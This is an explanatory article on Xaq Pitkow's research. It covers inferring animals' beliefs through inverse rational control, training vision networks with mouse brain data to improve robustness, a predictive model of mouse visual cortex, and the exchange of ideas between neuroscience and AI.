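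Moving images can also cause reflexive eye movements. To test for this, the researchers replayed the same scenes to the monkeys without the joystick. The tracking index averaged 0.27 during active steering and 0.08 during the replay. The replay index stayed low even after they corrected for where the monkeys were looking at the start. One monkey showed little difference between steering and replay, perhaps because it was still doing the task in its head.

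Eye movements also seem to help. In a second experiment, five people had to keep their eyes on a fixed cross during half the trials. In those trials, the correlation between the distance they travelled and the correct distance fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Looking towards the goal may make optic flow easier to interpret, or it may help people keep track of the goal's position so that they have less to remember. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and keeping the eyes still may also be distracting.

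### Rational but mistaken

To infer beliefs from actions alone, researchers have to assume something about how the two are related. They usually assume that behaviour is optimal, meaning that it earns as much reward as possible in the actual task. Pitkow makes the weaker assumption that behaviour is rational, which he defines in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021) as "optimal but for the wrong model". A rational animal does as well as it can given what it believes and wants, even if its beliefs are false. For example, people who overshoot the target because of the slow-speed prior are acting rationally on a wrong expectation.

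Inverse rational control is a method for finding those beliefs and goals. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of it. The paper's main example is an animal that searches boxes for food.

In a simplified version, an animal sits within reach of two boxes. An empty box has a 10% chance of refilling at each time step, and food stays there until the animal opens the box. Nothing on the outside shows whether there is food. Food is worth 1, and opening a box costs 0.3 in effort. If the animal opens a box every n steps, it expects an average gain per step of

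(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − c) / n

where p is the refill chance it assumes and c is the cost of opening. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the gain is highest at n = 10. Suppose the animal is right about the right-hand box but thinks the left one has a 20% chance of refilling. The best interval for the left box is then five steps, so the animal opens it twice as often as the right. It actually earns about 0.022 per step from the left box, when it could have earned 0.035. Its behaviour is not optimal, but it is rational.

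A researcher who sees only the actions works backwards:

1. Define a family of agents with different assumptions and costs. In this case the agents might assume refill chances of 10%, 20% and 30% for the left box.
2. Compute the best policy for each agent, meaning a rule that gives an action for every state of belief. With a cost of 0.3, these three agents would open the left box every ten, five and three steps.
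3. Find the agent whose policy makes the observed actions most likely. An animal that opens the box every five steps matches the agent that assumes 20%.
4. Read off that agent's beliefs at each moment. Its probability that the left box holds food is zero just after it opens the box. Over the next five steps the probability rises to 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%, and then the agent opens the box again.
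5. Look for neural activity that follows the same course.

Real animals are less regular than this, so the method lets the agents make some poor choices:

P(a | b) ∝ exp(Q(b, a) / τ)

Here b is the agent's current belief, and Q(b, a) is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a, with later rewards counting for less. The constant τ sets how erratic the agent is. When τ is small, the agent nearly always takes the best action. The probability of a whole sequence of actions then gives a score for each agent. Since the beliefs are hidden from the researcher too, the algorithm alternates between estimating the beliefs from the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to fit the actions better.

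#### Tests on simulated agents

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) first tried this on a simulated agent whose beliefs they had chosen. The agent could visit two boxes or rest between them, and food could appear or disappear in each box. Each box also showed one of five colours, and a redder colour meant food was more likely. At the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. The method approximately recovered the agent's assumptions and costs from 5,000 steps of behaviour. A new agent with the recovered values chose its actions and divided its time much as the original had.

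That version assumes that the researcher sees everything the animal sees. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues extended it to continuous movement and to sensory noise that only the animal experiences, as the firefly task requires, and tested it on simulated agents. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper gave too little detail for others to repeat the test, although the supplement linked to the code.

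The search for beliefs in neural activity also began with an artificial neural network. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* used a network that had learned a foraging task. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour. They found that its patterns of activity tracked those beliefs, changed from moment to moment as the beliefs should, and predicted the network's actions. The last two findings matter because a pattern could track a belief without the network using it. The results show that the analysis can find beliefs in a system that has them, which is a necessary step before anyone applies it to animals.

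#### Can any behaviour count as rational?

The main objection to the method is that different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same actions. The animal in the example might know the true refill chance but find the left box easier to open, with an effort of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Its best interval would again be five steps, but it would think there was a 41% chance of food when it opened the box, rather than the 67% implied by the original explanation. A researcher who chose the wrong explanation would look for the wrong signal in the brain.

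Goals can be ambiguous even when beliefs are known. Skalse and Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, describe this as one of the central difficulties in inferring preferences from behaviour. Inferring goals and beliefs together is harder. Even in their 2018 simulation, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow noticed that a higher penalty for pressing the button could offset overly optimistic beliefs about food.

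The claim that an animal is behaving rationally may also be impossible to disprove. When behaviour seems irrational, Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt, "it could be just that we didn't find the right reason". This is the problem of "Bayesian just-so stories" again, except that a researcher can now invent costs as well as priors to fit the behaviour.

Pitkow's reply is again to hold the model fixed and test it in a new situation. In the example, a researcher could make the left box harder to open, adding 0.4 to the cost. The animal that expects frequent refills should now wait 11 steps, and the one that found the box easy to open should wait 16. This change would distinguish two explanations that fitted the first experiment equally well. A mathematical result supports this strategy in the simpler problem where beliefs are known. If an agent chooses somewhat randomly, watching it in sufficiently different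 environments can determine its rewards up to a constant.

But no such test removes all ambiguity. Expected value is probability times utility, so a 50% chance of $200 has the same expected value as a certain $100. A model that doubles the probability of an outcome and halves its utility predicts the same choices, and Pitkow told Middlebrooks that no experiment can separate explanations that differ only in this way. A researcher has to assume something to choose between them, for instance that food is worth the same in either box.

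His reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Claims about what a particular animal believes can be tested once the researcher has made some assumptions about its goals, because a fixed model with particular beliefs and costs can fail in a new situation. The general claim that animals are rational can't be tested in the same way, because researchers can look for another model after each failure. Pitkow seems to treat it as a working assumption. He said in the same 2021 interview, "We cannot assume that agents behave rationally, but we often do!"

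### From simulations to animals

In 2021 Pitkow said his group was applying the method to worms, mice, monkeys and people. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reported the method's first use on experimental data. The fitted model reproduced the monkeys' steering well. It suggested that a monkey changes how much it relies on its senses when the controls behave unexpectedly, and that it values targets straight ahead more than those to the side. The second finding shows the difficulty with goals again, because a preference for straight-ahead targets could be hard to tell from a belief that turning is risky. Chen, Noel and colleagues later used the method to study autism in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (2024).

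Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024) next studied a monkey that moved among three food boxes with noisy colour cues, in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*. Working out the exact rule for updating beliefs is impractical in a task this complicated, so they used a simulator that runs many possible states of the boxes forward one step and gives more weight to those that fit what the monkey sees next. The resulting belief about each box behaved roughly like a timer whose speed depended on how good the box was. The analysis assumed that the monkey had already learned the true rules, so it didn't test for mistaken beliefs. It also allowed for switching between three strategies, and early results suggested that the monkey did switch. Such switching would be a problem for the original method, which looks for one policy that explains all of an animal's behaviour.

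The strongest evidence from real neurons comes from Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*. They recorded from a cortical area that combines visual, movement and decision signals while monkeys steered to hidden targets. A decoder could estimate a monkey's distance from the goal throughout each journey, although nothing on the screen showed it, and its estimates predicted how well the monkey would do on individual trials. When the researchers altered the task so that the monkey's usual model of the world no longer held, the neural representation of the hidden distance changed while those of sensory input and movement stayed stable, as one would expect if the neurons carry a belief that depends on an internal model. But the decoder was trained to estimate the monkey's physical distance from the goal,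 so the researchers did not take the method's last step, which is to find in a real brain the beliefs inferred from behaviour.

### When thinking has a price

Inverse rational control assumes that an animal makes the best possible use of its evidence, whatever its assumptions. But brains have limited computing capacity. In the 2021 interview, Pitkow said that an odd strategy might be rational for an animal with only 100 neurons, and that he wanted to add such limits to the models.

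Itzel Olivos-Castillo, Paul Schrater and Pitkow did so in *Control when confidence is costly* (2024). They started from a standard problem in control theory, in which an agent tries to keep a system near a target despite random disturbances and noisy sensors. The problem normally penalizes the agent for being off target and for the effort of its actions. They added a penalty for inference, which rises with how much the agent sharpens its estimate of the system's state. The agent can then lower its total penalty by controlling the system slightly less well, if that reduces the inference penalty enough.

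As the demands of the task change, the best strategy can switch abruptly from full inference to a family of approximations that require less computation, each of which misjudges how stable the world is. In every case the agent "moves more to think less", correcting more forcefully to keep the system where a rough estimate is good enough.

The work is mathematical and has yet to be tested on animals, but it makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because an animal that seems to hold a false belief about the world's stability may just be saving effort. The 2012 paper with Beck argued that brains approximate because exact inference is too hard. This later theory works out which approximation is worth using when the agent can also act.

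Ruiyi Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki asked a related question about the structure of the brain in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024). An inductive bias is a built-in assumption that makes a learning system more likely to reach some solutions than others. The researchers trained artificial networks on the firefly task. Some had separate modules for estimating the current state, judging its value and choosing an action, while others used the same units for all three. The modular networks learned better, performed better when the task changed, and behaved more like the monkeys. They also learned, without being told to, to combine their predictions with new observations according to how uncertain each was, much as Bayes' rule requires.

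The comparison shows that separate modules can help with this kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about why real brains have them, because constraints such as wiring length also shaped their evolution, and because the monkeys had a lifetime of other experience before the firefly task.

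## Brain-inspired AI with Andreas Tolias, and the move to Carnegie Mellon

During his decade in Houston, Pitkow also worked with Andreas Tolias, an experimental neuroscientist at Baylor whose laboratory recorded from thousands of neurons in the visual cortex at once. They wanted to find out what the cortex computes and whether engineers could use the answer to build better AI.

*Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 essay in *Neuron* by Pitkow, Tolias, Fabian Sinz, Jacob Reimer and Matthias Bethge, argues that engineers could use ideas from the brain to improve AI. Image-recognition networks at the time could match people on standard test photographs, but a little added noise could make them fail. Animals routinely recognise things in changing light and weather. The essay attributes this difference to inductive biases, the assumptions built into brains and networks.

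Such assumptions matter because many rules can fit the same examples. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can label them all correctly by detecting either cows or grass. Only its inductive bias determines which it learns, and a network that has learned to detect grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Brains seem to have better biases for the real world, so the essay proposes transferring those biases to machines. A designer could do this through a network's architecture, learning rule, training data or training objective, as summarised in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023).

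### Training a network to see like a mouse

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues, including senior authors Pitkow and Tolias, tested the idea by changing the training goal. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each while using a microscope to record about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. The mice's heads were held still, but they could run on a treadmill.

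The researchers made the network treat pictures as alike when the mouse brain does, without trying to copy individual neurons. Each photograph produces a list of responses, one per neuron. The similarity S of two photographs is the cosine of the angle between their lists, after subtracting the average response. S is 1 if the two patterns of activity are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if opposite.

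The mice saw most photographs only once, and a single response is very noisy. The team therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and calculated the similarities from the predictions. For 100 photographs that the mice saw ten times, the team could check the results against averaged recordings. Similarities from the predictions correlated with the averaged ones at 0.73, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single viewings.

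They then trained a standard network to sort small greyscale pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with an extra penalty for each pair of the mouse's photographs:

total loss = classification loss + α × [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

S_network is the similarity of the same two photographs inside the artificial network, and α sets the penalty's weight. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. If the mouse brain gives a pair a similarity of 0.5 and the network gives it 0.8, the penalty is (1.10 − 0.55)², or about 0.3. Training reduces both parts of the loss, so the network learns to classify pictures while representing the similarities between them somewhat as a mouse brain does.

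With the heaviest noise added to the test pictures, the mouse-trained network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network and 10% for guessing. The mouse-trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on clean pictures. Using the raw recordings without the predictive model did not give the same benefit.

The team also tried adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network misclassify it. These changes are often too faint for people to notice. The table shows the median size of the smallest successful change, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

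| Similarities used in training | Smallest change that fooled the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 |
| From another artificial network | 0.0028 |
| From mice, shuffled among the pictures | 0.0030 |
| From mice | 0.0034 |

Shuffling destroys the information about which pictures the mouse brain treats as alike, yet the shuffled version still gave more than half of the improvement. Much of the protection against attacks therefore came from having an extra constraint of this kind, whatever its content. The gain was also small compared with that of the leading defence, which trains a network on attacked pictures. A network trained that way withstood changes of 0.029, more than eight times as large. Li and colleagues point out that this defence takes a lot of computation and works less well against kinds of attack not used in training.

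They did not know which feature of the mouse data had helped, and called this the most important question. If they could answer it, engineers could build the feature in directly, without needing the recordings.

### How much of the benefit needs a brain?

The 2023 paper, again with Tolias and Pitkow as senior authors, concluded that the networks had learned to rely on coarse information. Any picture is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Random noise and the adversarial image changes that fool ordinary networks tend to be strongest at high frequencies, so a network that relies on low frequencies should be harder to fool.

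To measure this preference, Li and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different category. As they raised the cut-off, the hybrid included more of the first picture, until the network switched its answer to that picture's category. An ordinary network switched at a cut-off of 53% of the highest frequency the picture could contain. The mouse-trained network switched at 37%, so it needed fewer of the first picture's frequencies to recognise it.

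They found the same preference in networks that other groups had made robust without any brain data. They also put a fixed layer of blur in front of an ordinary network and trained it as usual. On small pictures, this was about as robust as the more sophisticated methods. Too much blur hurt performance, and the link between frequency and robustness was weaker for larger photographs. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) later connected blurring with a closer match to human behaviour.

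Using mice probably made the effect look larger, because mice have blurry vision. At the picture sizes used in each experiment, a typical neuron in the mouse's primary visual cortex preferred patterns that repeat about 2.7 times across the picture, compared with about 16 times for a monkey's. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues had trained a network to classify pictures and predict monkey neurons' responses at the same time. That network also became more robust, but the 2023 analysis found a much weaker shift towards low frequencies. The monkey data must have contributed something else, and Safarani and colleagues' own analysis suggests that their network focused more on the salient parts of a picture.

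Later work has largely removed the need for brain data in the original mouse experiment. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid noticed that the similarities from the mouse data had a correlation of 0.83 with similarities computed from the pictures' pixels. They replaced the mouse data with a crude rule that treats two pictures as alike if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, as opposites if it is below −0.8, and otherwise as unrelated. Networks trained with this rule were as robust as the mouse-trained ones to random noise and two kinds of attack. Both failed against the same third attack, which is further evidence that the rule captures most of what the mouse data contributed.

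In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied networks trained to match brain scans from seven areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas, which respond to whole objects, resisted adversarial attacks better than those matched to the primary visual cortex. Shuffled brain data gave no such benefit in this study. The more robust networks also relied more on low frequencies, as expected from the 2023 explanation.

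Shao and colleagues then tested whether the preference for low frequencies caused the robustness. They trained new networks on sets of pictures, scrambling everything except the low frequencies in up to half of the pictures. These networks came to prefer low frequencies far more strongly than the brain-trained ones did, but became only slightly more robust. The team also examined a middle band of frequencies that people depend on to recognise objects. Reliance on this band correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with robustness among the original networks, yet training networks to use it made them less robust.

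This does not contradict the blurring result, because a fixed layer of blur also acts on the attacked picture and so weakens fine-grained changes directly, whereas Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures. But it does mean that a preference for coarse information can accompany robustness without explaining most of it. Shao and colleagues suspect that the later visual areas help because of how they separate categories of object, but this has not been tested. As of 2026, engineers can get the benefit of the mouse data without using mice, but nobody has found a simple substitute for the data from later human visual areas.

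### A model that predicts the visual cortex

Pitkow and Tolias also used AI to study the brain. The predictive model that cleaned up the mouse recordings in 2019 was one of a series. The largest is described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), which has about twenty authors, including Pitkow. A foundation model is a large network that learns from a broad collection of data and then adapts to new tasks with little further training.

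Recordings from one mouse last only an hour or so, which is too short to learn everything about how its visual cortex works. The team therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, covering about 66,000 neurons. They used these recordings to train a shared core that turns video into visual features. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts that differ between animals, which account for where the mouse is looking, how its running and arousal affect its neurons, and how each neuron combines the features.

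They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the neurons allows, so a perfect score is 1. Even without the shared core, the new design scored 25% to 46% higher than the previous best model on the same data. The same collaboration, including Pitkow, had produced that earlier model. To score above 0.65 on new videos, a model built from scratch needed more than an hour of recordings from each mouse, while one with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

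The model also worked on stimuli that none of its parts had seen in training, such as drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. This is a harder test because earlier models trained on natural videos did poorly on artificial patterns. With the shared core, 16 minutes of natural video were enough to score above 0.55 on drifting stripes, compared with more than an hour without it. For the roughly 11% of neurons most selective for orientation, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

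Researchers can therefore run experiments on the model that they have no time to run on the animal. This was particularly useful for MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then sliced a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex to map the wiring under an electron microscope. Researchers could still test new stimuli on the model after the mouse had died. The model, which was given no anatomical data, describes each neuron's visual behaviour with 512 numbers. Using only these numbers, a simple classifier correctly identified which of four visual areas a neuron came from 68% of the time, against 25% by chance, and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to 32% of the time, against 9% by chance.

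Pitkow told Middlebrooks that such models describe what happens, but not how the brain does it or what it should do. He sees them as a way to repackage data so that researchers can query it more easily. The next step is to look for structure that the model shares with the brain, even though its artificial neurons don't correspond to real ones. So far the model covers only mice watching a screen, with their heads held still and no task to do.

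### Carnegie Mellon and ARNI

According to his profile in The Transmitter, Pitkow moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh around 2023, after a decade in Houston. He has a professorship in the Neuroscience Institute and a courtesy appointment in the Department of Machine Learning. VIICTR still lists him as an adjunct at Baylor.

He runs the Lab for the Algorithmic Brain, or LAB, and jokes that the "Lab" in the name stands for the whole name. He uses "algorithm" to mean a series of steps that the brain reuses in different situations. He told Middlebrooks that if every part of every brain did something different, there would be little for a scientist to understand.

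Pitkow helps direct the NSF AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence (ARNI), which works on NeuroAI, the use of AI to study brains and of ideas from brains to build AI. The computer scientist Richard Zemel leads the institute from Columbia University, with researchers from 12 other institutions, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Neuroscience + Artificial Intelligence = NeuroAI*. Pitkow sits on its executive committee and co-leads its research on robust and flexible learning, according to AI Institutes, a directory of the NSF's institutes. Kenneth Miller, one of his postdoctoral mentors at Columbia, is also on the committee.

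He is also ARNI's outreach lead for Neuromatch Academy, which teaches students around the world. He and collaborators, several of them from ARNI, developed the academy's NeuroAI course. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a Columbia neuroscientist, expected the course to help define the new field.

### Learning what one can act on

When Middlebrooks asked about his favourite current project, Pitkow named the Simons Collaboration for Ecological Neuroscience. It began in July 2025, is due to run for ten years, and involves about 20 people, including six theory teams. It had no publications when he spoke that August.

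The project draws on an idea from the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson, who argued in the 1960s that animals see the world in terms of what they can do with it. A person, for example, might see a cup as something to grasp, fill or throw. James Gibson called these possibilities affordances.

Pitkow contrasts this with two standard accounts of learning. In reinforcement learning, an animal learns whatever helps it get rewards. This is efficient, but the animal may ignore something that becomes useful when the world changes. In the other account, the brain builds a model of everything that causes its sensations. That prepares the animal for almost anything, but it takes a lot of data and brainpower to learn facts the animal may never use. The project's hypothesis, which falls between these, is that animals prioritize learning about things they can affect, whether or not those things currently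 bring a reward.

To test this hypothesis, the collaboration is designing tasks for mice, monkeys, bats, human adults and babies. The tasks include some signals that the subject can't influence, some that it can control and some that bring rewards. Suppose a mouse can move a light by turning a wheel, but gets no reward for doing so, while a second light moves by itself. An animal that learns only from rewards should ignore both lights, and one that models everything should learn about both. If the hypothesis is right, the mouse should learn mainly about the light it can move.

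The Gibsons also held that perception is direct, with no intermediate steps of computation. Pitkow thinks this is plainly false as a general account of the brain, though it may describe some simple reactions. For example, a lizard looking for shelter could be wired to move towards a growing dark patch beneath a rising bright one without representing an overhang.

### What neuroscience and AI can offer each other

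The Middlebrooks interview is also the fullest source for Pitkow's public views on AI. In it, he discusses the science but not AI risk or governance.

Pitkow sees AI as a test of neuroscience, because anyone who claims to understand part of the brain should be able to build something that works the same way. He also thinks neuroscience still has ideas to offer AI, including one based on the structure of single neurons. A standard artificial neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed function. Many neurons in the cortex have two main groups of input branches, so Pitkow considers a unit that computes two separate sums and learns how to combine them. He says such units naturally learn to multiply the two sums.

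Multiplication lets one signal control another. If v is 0, u has no effect, and if v is −1, u's effect is reversed. If each is 1 or −1, the product is negative exactly when they differ, a condition that a single standard neuron with a simple threshold cannot detect. VIICTR lists a 2022 paper on this subject by Pitkow and three colleagues, *Two-Argument Activation Functions Learn Soft XOR Operations Like Cortical Neurons*.

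Similar products are central to the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Pitkow acknowledges that computer scientists were already experimenting with such products in the 1960s. The idea may therefore be more useful for explaining why real neurons have this shape than for improving AI.

He also suggests that brains represent which things directly affect which others. In his example, he is sitting on a chair, the chair stands on the floor, and the walls hold up the floor. If someone puts a yoga mat under the chair, the rest of this structure stays the same. A generic network might have to learn the new situation from scratch, while a brain that knew the structure could update just one part of it. He calls this a hypothesis he wants to test, and his group is developing ways to look for such structures in neural activity.

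Pitkow also wants neuroscience to adopt machine learning's habit of using shared benchmarks. He credits ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li's large collection of labelled photographs, with spurring progress in computer vision, and expects large neural datasets to do the same for neuroscience by giving researchers common targets. But a benchmark is useful only while it tests something people care about. A model of the brain may do well on striped patterns and fail on natural pictures, so the tests have to keep getting broader. Testing the cortical model on new kinds of stimulus is one example.

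Pitkow calls the lack of an account of learning "the biggest gaping hole in neuroscience". Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which means they calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the overall error, then adjust all the connections to reduce it. The brain can't do exactly this, because changes at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, depend largely on signals available nearby. It might approximate gradient descent, but nobody knows how.

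Researchers can now record up to a million neurons at once, but they can't yet watch large numbers of synapses change. Pitkow once tried to infer a very simple learning rule from neural activity alone, and says that even inferring connection strengths this way is often impossible. He would like to measure synapses directly while an animal learns something quickly. One candidate, which he credits to the neuroscientist Bobby Kasthuri, is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother. Imprinting is so fast and changes behaviour so much that the synaptic changes might be big enough to find.
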